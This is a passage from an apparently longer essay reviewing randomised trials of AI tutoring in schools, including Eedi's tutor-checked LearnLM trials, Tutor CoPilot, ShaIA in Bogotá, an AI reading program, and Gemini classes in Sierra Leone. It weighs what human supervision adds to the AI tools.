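*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the pupil was randomly assigned to a chat in which a human tutor either wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching. In supervised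 chats, the tutor approved, edited or replaced every draft before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of chat.

| Help after a mistake | Right on the second try | Right at least once in the rest of the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

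The last column matters most, because pupils answered those questions without help. The supervised model's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of chat, so their opinions of AI can't easily explain the difference. But the tutors may have narrowed it by using methods from LearnLM's drafts when they tutored alone. Three of the five interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from the drafts.

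The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. They changed 926 drafts, about a quarter, while the doctors in Shanghai changed 1% of insulin doses, so the tutors had much more opportunity to affect the result.

The tutors spent very little of their effort correcting the mathematics. About 44% of their changes adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience or already understood. Another 20% adjusted the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats.

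A review after the trial found factual errors in only five drafts, none of them harmful. But the review examined only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any wrong explanation that a tutor approved without noticing. The trial therefore can't show what share of all errors the tutors caught.

It also has no group in which LearnLM wrote to pupils without a tutor's approval, so it is unclear whether the tutors' changes raised or lowered pupils' results. The changes may have lowered them by ending useful questioning too early.

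Some of the protection came from the designers, who instructed LearnLM not to give away answers, to ask one question at a time and to let pupils leave when they wanted to. Eedi's *Launched* explains such limits by citing an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave pupils an unrestricted AI tutor. The pupils did better while they had it, but on later tests without it they did worse than pupils who had never used AI. Measuring how much a human tutor adds to these instructions would require comparing the restricted model with and without one.

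Such a trial could keep some supervision in place. As with the insulin doses, researchers could randomise only the disputed cases, sending the pupil either the original draft or the tutor's version. If the tutor had corrected a factual error, the pupil would always get the corrected version. Asking a pupil one question too many is much less risky than giving a patient the wrong dose.

### A larger trial with a broader test

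Eedi and Google ran a second trial between April and July 2026. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils at ten British schools, who used the platform for one lesson a week. Each pupil received one of four kinds of help throughout the trial: Eedi's standard materials, a human tutor, an AI tutor, or an AI tutor that also received a summary of the pupil's past misconceptions and working habits. A person again approved every AI message.

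Pupils with an AI or human tutor answered 56–58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for those with standard materials. The AI and human tutors did about equally well, so the larger trial did not replicate the supervised model's earlier advantage.

The gain did not appear on a broader test. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) used the change in scores on Star Maths, a standardised test, as its registered main outcome. Among the 916 pupils who took the test before and after, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with standard materials, and those with a human tutor scored slightly lower. Tutored pupils probably covered fewer topics in more depth.

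Ten weekly lessons of about half an hour add up to five or six hours, which is not much time to change a general mathematics score. The comparison was also demanding, because pupils without a tutor still had Eedi's exercises and videos, which an earlier trial had found effective. Even so, the result weakens any claim based on questions that closely resemble those a pupil has just practised, including claims based on the Kenyan app scores.

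Girls with a tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without one, while boys with a tutor did worse. The researchers call this finding tentative and suggest that some boys may have taken a compulsory conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure. If so, the tutors could soften the messages but not fix the problem, because the platform determined when a conversation started, and checking its messages gave the tutors no say over whether a pupil needed the conversation at all.

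The summary of each pupil's history made little difference. Bibi Groot, who leads Eedi's research on impact, thinks this is because the wrong answer had already revealed the misconception to the AI.

Other evidence on AI tutors is less favourable. Tes's *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a study in which human teachers taught maths more effectively than AI tutors, and one AI tool struggled to give good feedback. Eedi's tutor may do well partly because its questions reveal what a pupil has misunderstood, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to work this out.

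The planned American trials may not show how valuable human checking is. After the first British trial, Eedi announced an American one with the company Imagine Learning for 2026. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (May 2026) then described a year-long trial in two school districts, with at least 500 pupils and continued human supervision, as the company's first in the United States. Its results are therefore unlikely before the summer of 2027.

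Eedi is moving away from having people approve each message. Groot told The 74 that having expert tutors monitor the AI is expensive and can't be done on a large scale. In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI writes to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, a trial planned for about 236 British classes in 2026–27, the AI starts a conversation after a pupil makes a mistake, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks. That trial compares classes using the package with classes taught as usual, so it will show whether the package works but not how much the human tutors contribute.

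### Software that advises the person teaching

In these trials the software wrote and a person checked its work, whereas Tutor CoPilot advises a tutor, who writes to the pupil. Its developers at Stanford University told Education Week (2024) that many online tutors are novices who need support during a lesson as well as training beforehand. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can ask Tutor CoPilot for suggestions, such as a guiding question, and then use, edit or ignore them.

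In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues published a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the software were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The gain was nine points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the software asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, although some complained that its suggestions did not suit the pupil's age.

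If half the tutors counted as lower-rated, a nine-point gain for their pupils and a four-point gain overall would mean that the higher-rated tutors' pupils gained nothing. This suggests that the software mainly supplied skills that weaker tutors lacked. It resembles the general finding that people gain most from AI when it is better than they are. The trial had no group of pupils taught by the software alone, so it can't show whether the tutors improved on its suggestions or merely passed them on.

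It does show that inexperienced people can benefit from advice they are free to reject. This was far from certain, since tutors judging examples of praise in Chen and colleagues' experiment often overrode correct advice. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, also conclude that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. They found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools, so this conclusion rests on very few trials.

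The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to favour AI that supports tutors over AI that replaces them, because the strongest results so far come from tools built for tutors. This fairly summarises a small body of evidence, but mastering one lesson's topic is a narrow measure. The second Eedi trial found a larger gain on closely related questions and none on the standardised test.

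In a trial in Bogotá, mathematics teachers in low-income areas got advice before the lesson from ShaIA, a program that drafts lesson plans. The teacher describes the class, selects the 10 to 15 characteristics that seem most important from a list of 35, and chooses among suggested teaching strategies. A language model uses these choices to write plans and activities. The plan therefore depends partly on the teacher's judgement, and the teacher still decides what to do with it in class. The plans are tailored to a class with mixed needs rather than to each pupil.

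*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports preliminary results from tests taken about three months after the trial began. Across 28 schools, pupils whose schools had been offered ShaIA scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics. But some schools had declined to take part, which weakened the random assignment. In the 20 schools from groups where random assignment had worked as planned, the estimated difference was between 0.06 and 0.13 standard deviations, depending on the adjustments, and was not statistically significant.

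The researchers also report a larger estimate, about 0.4, from comparisons within groups of similar schools. Among the schools tested, few of these groups had both a school with ShaIA and one without it, so this figure deserves little weight. The final tests, due by the end of 2026, should give a better estimate.

Even if there were a clear gain, its cause would be uncertain, because teachers might have improved through the training, the drafts or the effort of thinking about their pupils' differences. About three-quarters of the programme's cost per teacher went on support such as workshops and school visits rather than on the software. Researchers could test what teachers' choices added to the drafts by giving some teachers plans based on their own description of the class and others plans based on a standard description.

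### Keeping pupils at work

Some software fails because pupils hardly use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program in American primary schools. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to use it on their own and others to use it in small groups with a tutor. The tutors talked with pupils about how things were going, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading or check the program's output. In one district the tutors were staff of an after-school programme, and in the other, older pupils.

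Pupils working alone were supposed to use the program for at least an hour a week. They averaged 2.2 minutes in the first district and 5.2 in the second, and nearly half never used it. Tutors raised the average by about one minute in the first district and 4.4 minutes in the second, even though tutors and pupils spent part of each session talking. Pupils with tutors also read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other.

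Reading scores did not improve in either district. The extra use over the whole trial came to about 22 minutes per pupil in one district and 98 minutes in the other, far too little to expect a measurable gain. The program's maker says pupils usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. These trials therefore show that a person can get pupils to use the software more, but they are a poor test of whether a person makes it teach better.

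Among pupils without tutors, those who used the program tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education. Quicker pupils also used the app more in Kenya, although the teacher there handed out the phone. Someone who keeps pupils working may be most useful to those who would otherwise avoid the software, provided that person doesn't simply give it to whoever is free.

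Use was much heavier in a trial in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes were to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the aims, wrote opening questions for pupils to put to Gemini, and introduced the topic. Pupils then worked with Gemini in pairs before the teacher led a discussion and summed up.

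Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on an independently run test (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

The classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average. The American figures imply that even pupils with a tutor used the reading program for little more than an hour in one district and about three and a half hours in the other. This difference in use may explain much of the difference in results, but the pupils' ages, the subjects and the software also differed.

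In the Sierra Leone trial, nobody approved each of Gemini's messages. Pupils and Gemini exchanged more than 113,000 messages, and according to Google's analysis, only about 2% of Gemini's gave a direct solution. The gain shows that a classroom can benefit from AI without a person checking each message. Checking might still have helped, since a teacher might have noticed when an explanation was too hard for a particular pair of pupils.

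The report says the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's. This is plausible, but the trial can't establish it, because the comparison classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini and no pupils used Gemini without a teacher leading the lesson. A third group that spent the same time on Gemini, with an adult present only to keep order, would show how much the teachers' planning and discussion added.

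Stronger pupils gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.06 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average, and about 0.45 for one who started one standard deviation above. In the Lumilo trial, by contrast, the weakest pupils gained most. Giving teachers live information like Lumilo's might help the pupils whom Gemini helped least, since a teacher walking round a class of pairs can easily miss a pair that is stuck.

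None of these classroom trials used pupils' genetic data, so they provide no evidence on whether teachers could use a polygenic score well. The second Eedi trial gives a reason to doubt that a score would help with the next step in a lesson, because even a summary of a pupil's own past mistakes added little to what the latest wrong answer had shown.
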